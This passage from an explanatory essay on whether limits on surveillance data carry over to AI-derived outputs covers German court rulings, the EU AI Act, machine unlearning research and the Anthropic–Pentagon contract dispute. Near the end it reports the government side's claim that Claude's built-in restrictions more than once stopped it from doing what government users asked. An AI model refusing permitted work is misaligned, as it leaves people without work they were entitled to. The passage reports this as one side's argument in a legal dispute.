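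Keeping data off central servers helped too, though less than its supporters sometimes suggest. TraceTogether kept most of its data on phones, but Singapore's police could still order a person to hand over the phone. A phone using exposure notification would have given them only random codes. The cryptographer Vanessa Teague, quoted by McGuirk, pointed out that Britain and New Zealand ran check-in systems without a central record of people's movements. Police there would have had no list to request if they were looking for witnesses to a shooting.

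Several of these cases came to light because someone asked. In Singapore, the questions came from a citizen and an MP. Western Australia's health department disclosed the police orders only when the state auditor asked about access to the data. The auditor also found that the department did not monitor its access logs for improper use. When politicians in Rhineland-Palatinate asked about other cases, they learned of several. Some police forces elsewhere probably used pandemic data too, and nobody has asked them about it.

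Even the COVIDSafe law had a gap that would matter at the station. It protected data from the app, but its definition of that data left out what contact tracers learned from other sources. If the app led a tracer to a woman, and she said on the phone that she had spent the evening with her brother, the ban did not cover what she said about him. The regulator also found that health officials had been copying app data into their own paper and electronic records. Similarly, if a parliament ordered the security service to delete all the station footage, the name of the man on the concourse might still survive in a summary the software had written.

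## Does a limit on data carry over to what AI derives from it?

If parliament orders the security service to delete "the footage", the service's lawyers could argue that a summary naming the man on the concourse may stay on file, because it contains no film and is a different document. The man would reply that the summary gives the drug squad everything they wanted from the film.

### The same information or a new product?

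The man's argument treats an output as the same information in another form. Otherwise, an agency could avoid any limit by having its software paraphrase the data. Justice Holmes reasoned this way about the copied papers in *Silverthorne*, and Germany's constitutional court did the same when it applied its transfer rule to information derived from intelligence data.

Applying every restriction on the data to every output can be too strict, though. Suppose the software counts the people on platform 4 and finds a dangerous crush at 18:10. The count comes from restricted footage, but it identifies nobody, and keeping it from the railway's safety staff would protect no one's privacy.

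Inherited limits can also be too weak. A woman who uses the station appears in dozens of clips, and each shows only what other passengers saw. Face recognition can link the clips into a record showing that she takes the hospital train every Tuesday and meets the same man every Friday. Limits that suited a single clip are too weak for this record. People who regard an output as a new product therefore want the law to restrict the analysis as well as the data that goes into it.

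### The German ruling of 2023

The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted both arguments in its ruling on police software in Hesse and Hamburg. Limits on the original data still apply inside the software, so the data needs labels showing where it came from. The judges also treated the analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, as in the 2020 ruling on data-mining. The analysis affects everyone whose data the software processes, including people it never picks out.

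The court explained that purpose limitation comes from a time when people linked files by hand, which limited how many they could process. Analysis software is meant to remove that limit. The judges considered this a legitimate aim, but they thought the software could build profiles of people's movements and relationships that manual searches could not. Purpose limitation might not be enough protection against such profiling.

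They did not set one standard for all software. The more tightly a law restricts the data and the methods, the weaker the reason police need for an analysis:

| What the law can restrict | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The police force's own files | Intelligence services or social networks |
| People covered | Suspects and their close contacts | Anyone in the files |
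| How files get in | An officer adds them for each case | The system includes them automatically |
| Type of search | Police look up a known person | The software looks for unusual patterns |
| Result | A dangerous place | A rating of how dangerous a person is |

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set few such limits, so the court required at least an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. It was particularly wary of self-learning software, because people may no longer be able to check how it reached a result. Police may use such software only with special procedural safeguards.

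Hesse's police used the software in roughly 14,000 cases a year, about 86 per cent of them under the part of the law that the court found unconstitutional. The court declared void the equivalent part of Hamburg's law, which police there had never used. It let Hesse keep its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under stricter conditions. Police had to explain in writing why each analysis met the conditions and why the data was suitable. They also had to leave out anything from bugged homes, remote computer searches, phone taps, phone traffic records, long-term observation, undercover officers or informants.

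Leaving sensitive data out of the software is cruder than labelling it, but easier to check. A link chart cannot reveal a bugged conversation if the software never received the recording.

The judges did not decide whether Hesse's system respected purpose limitation in practice or whether it had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued these points fully enough. The ruling concerns police, and interface, a think tank, notes that it does not apply directly to intelligence services, so the security service at the station could not simply infer its own duties from it.

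### What German legislatures did next

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new state and federal legislation after the ruling. The court had also demanded improvements without rejecting the power itself in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies. This gives some support to critics who think its rulings work as instructions for governments. But legislatures have not followed the instructions very closely. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the court explained in detail how to limit the data in an analysis, and they find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of that guidance.

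In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (2026), Botta objects to the storage of data even before anyone searches it. Police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in a permanent pool, and Botta considers the laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits or thresholds for storing it. Hesse had a partial answer, as its interior minister told the court that the platform synchronised regularly with the police databases, so records that police deleted there also disappeared from the platform. Synchronising removes copies inside the system, but not a link chart that an officer has already printed.

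The revised law in Hesse and a similar one in Bavaria both face constitutional complaints. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, criticises Hesse's rules for leaving the methods of analysis almost completely open, while the supplier treats the software's inner workings as a trade secret. In *Black box Palantir*, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) sets out its complaint about Bavaria and says police software there draws in people with no connection to any crime.

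Other states have gone ahead anyway. *Schlagwort*, a running list of reports by the German news site Netzpolitik, records that Saxony passed a similar law despite protests, and that North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts the legality of its version. In Baden-Württemberg, an "experimental clause" opens police data to commercial companies. In Berlin, the Left and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review a police law that allows, among other things, training AI systems on police data. If the court considers that provision, it may have to decide whether police can use their files this way.

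At federal level, the governing coalition amended a bill in July 2026 to cover cameras at railway stations, which the federal police patrol. According to *Schlagwort*, the software is meant to identify people, classify their behaviour and follow them from one camera to the next. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) lists live face recognition among the new powers. Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that, after a bungled vote in July, the Bundestag took its final vote on 25 September on the version amended by its interior committee. The bill passed, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, agreed to it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). An ordinary German police law now contains much of what the imaginary country used a bombing to justify.

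Separate bills would give the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office analysis software like Hesse's. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills do nothing to stop officers from searching all the data for a single item, and leave open how people could challenge the results.

### When a judge refuses permission

The EU's AI Act deals with outputs more directly. Police who start an urgent live search must delete its "results and outputs" if a judge refuses permission. That clearly covers an alert from the search, and probably an analyst's note that repeats the alert. A model that engineers later trained on the images is harder to classify as a result of the search.

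Also, police have to delete data under this rule only if the judge refuses the search. If the judge approves the search for the bomber, other laws govern how long police may keep a match and what they may do with it.

The Act excludes AI systems that an agency uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the security service could run the station system without following the Act. A recital, part of the Act's official explanation, adds that such a system comes under the Act if someone also uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The drug squad therefore could not borrow the software without bringing it under the Act. But the squad may never use the software and may receive only a text message. Since the Act mainly regulates people who supply or use AI systems, it is unclear whether reading the message counts as using the system.

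A different rule covers searches of stored footage for a suspect's face. Police need approval from a judge or another authority, in advance or within 48 hours, and must delete the personal data linked to the search if they don't get approval. This is one of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, a class that usually includes police analysis tools, according to Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The postponement does not affect the rule for live searches, which has applied since February 2025.

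Britain, no longer bound by EU law, is planning its own. Under the Home Office plans of November 2026, police could use face recognition only when they believe wanted people may be in the area. Independent testers would check the software for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog would supervise police forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation, extends the planned law to similar technologies and other public bodies.

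An injunction would stop future searches, but it would not by itself delete the matches a force already has, and those could be hard to find. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, audited five police forces and told them to keep clear records of where personal information comes from, how they use it and who receives it. The forces did worse on searches of stored images than on live ones. If a force does not know where an image came from, it can't tell which of its matches a deletion order covers.

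### What the deleted footage leaves behind

At the station, suppose the cameras film the drug sale on 20 March and the system destroys the footage 30 days later, on 19 April. By then the information has spread:

- The software has sent an alert, and an analyst has forwarded it to a colleague by text message.
- The analyst has written a note about the man.
- Someone has added his face to the watchlist.
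- Engineers have used some of the month's images to improve the face-recognition model.

Destroying the footage changes none of these. The service could deal with some of them by attaching a source label to everything it derives from the footage, for example "station order 7, camera 12, 20 March, delete by 19 April". When the footage expires, the system deletes everything with that label.

Labels work best for the watchlist entry, which matters most to the man. The system stores his face there as a list of numbers, so it can recognise him next week without the original film. Labels are less useful for the text message, because the service's software doesn't control the colleague's phone. The service would have to keep a list of recipients and ask each of them to delete the message.

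The analyst's note raises another problem because it may combine the footage with a tip from an informant, which the service is allowed to keep. Deleting the whole note would also delete the tip, but it's hard to delete only the part that came from the footage when a note such as "seen dealing again" doesn't make clear which part that is.

The man's lawyer may need proof that the alert existed, so the service could seal one copy for a judge to open if a case comes to court, and remove all other copies from everyday use.

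### Can a model forget a face?

Training a model adjusts millions of numbers to improve its answers. No single number contains a particular face, but the model can still reveal information about the images it was trained on. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed recognisable faces from a simple face-recognition model, using only a person's name and access to the model.

The station's engineers might have a good reason to train on the footage. The month's 3,000 false matches show which faces the software misidentifies, and training on them could stop it from mistaking the commuter for a suspect. But her face, collected under an emergency order, would then have helped shape a tool that the service may use for years.

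Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The surest way is to retrain it without that data, which can be slow and expensive. Engineers can reduce the work by planning ahead. For example, they could divide the 3,000 images into ten groups of 300, train a separate small model on each group, and combine the models' answers. If the commuter's images are all in one group, they have to retrain only that group's model, which is about a tenth of the work, but if her images are spread over all ten groups, they have to retrain every model.

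Methods that need less computing adjust a finished model to push it away from the unwanted data, but the evidence on them is discouraging. In research presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had been adjusted to remove their knowledge of certain texts. With methods designed to keep the model otherwise useful, the models retained on average 21 per cent of that knowledge. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to run them on cheaper computers. The adjustments had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding largely undid them.

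Zora Che and colleagues reported the same year that they could reverse leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. So unlearning may hide information from ordinary users, but much less reliably from someone who holds the model, as the security service would.

Results for language models may not carry over to face recognition. Nearly 1,200 teams entered a 2023 contest to remove what an age-guessing model had learned from particular people's faces, and the best entries did better than earlier methods. The organisers also found that measuring whether the removal worked is itself a research problem, which makes it hard for a court to rely on an agency's claim that it did.

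Even perfect unlearning would do little for the man on the concourse. Face-recognition software can compare faces that weren't in its training data, so it could still find him as long as his entry stayed on the watchlist. The commuter might even be worse off, because software that had unlearned her images could start confusing her with the suspect again.

### Deleting the whole model

Regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete a model, which avoids the question of what the model retains from its training data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, required the photo-storage company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading those users. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model did not use the pictures, so the order probably affected it less than it might seem.

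Two years later the commission reached a settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Staff had followed some of them around shops or accused them in front of other people. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for security for five years, delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

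These orders treat a model as something the company should never have had, which removes much of the reward for collecting the data. They are also blunt, because a model trained on ten million lawful pictures and a thousand unlawful ones may have to be deleted entirely, and people who benefited from its accuracy would lose that benefit.

The commission has no such power over a security service. European data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they can order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, but they were interpreting the general privacy law, which does not cover national security. Britain's surveillance tribunal declined to make MI5 destroy even the raw data it had held unlawfully.

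A parliament could make deletion much easier by requiring the service to keep a copy of the model from before the emergency. When the emergency order ends, the service would return to that copy. It would lose any improvements it had made in the meantime, and the commuter would again risk being mistaken for the suspect.

### Can the supplier refuse?

Governments often buy analysis software from private companies, whose contracts may limit how officials use it. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *A New Operating System of the State*, worry that dependence on such companies will gradually erode purpose limitation. But in the best-known dispute of 2026, the supplier wanted a tighter limit than the government did.

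The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, from a later court opinion, that the company had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. It refused on 26 February, and he designated it a risk to the military's supply chain, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude.

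The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* summarises Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic in court, and ACLU and CDT (2026) stressed how much data the DoW and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. This is a good reason to doubt that "any lawful use" protects people, because an agency may have collected the data lawfully, and in many countries no law yet covers what software can derive from it.

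The government's supporters think the choice belongs to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The concern has some basis, since Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. People who dislike the Pentagon's plans may welcome the company's veto, but they would probably object if another company used one to block a surveillance reform.

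Each side has won a victory in court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). Her order blocked the ban but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

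On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, and thought it had acted because of the contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

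Whoever wins, the Pentagon can look for a supplier that objects less. A contract term therefore restrains a government mainly when competing products are worse or their makers insist on the same limit.

The maker of the station's face-recognition software could use its contract to forbid searches for ordinary crime. That might stop the drug squad from running its own searches, if the company checked. But the man on the concourse might never see the contract, and would struggle to enforce it because he is not a party to it.
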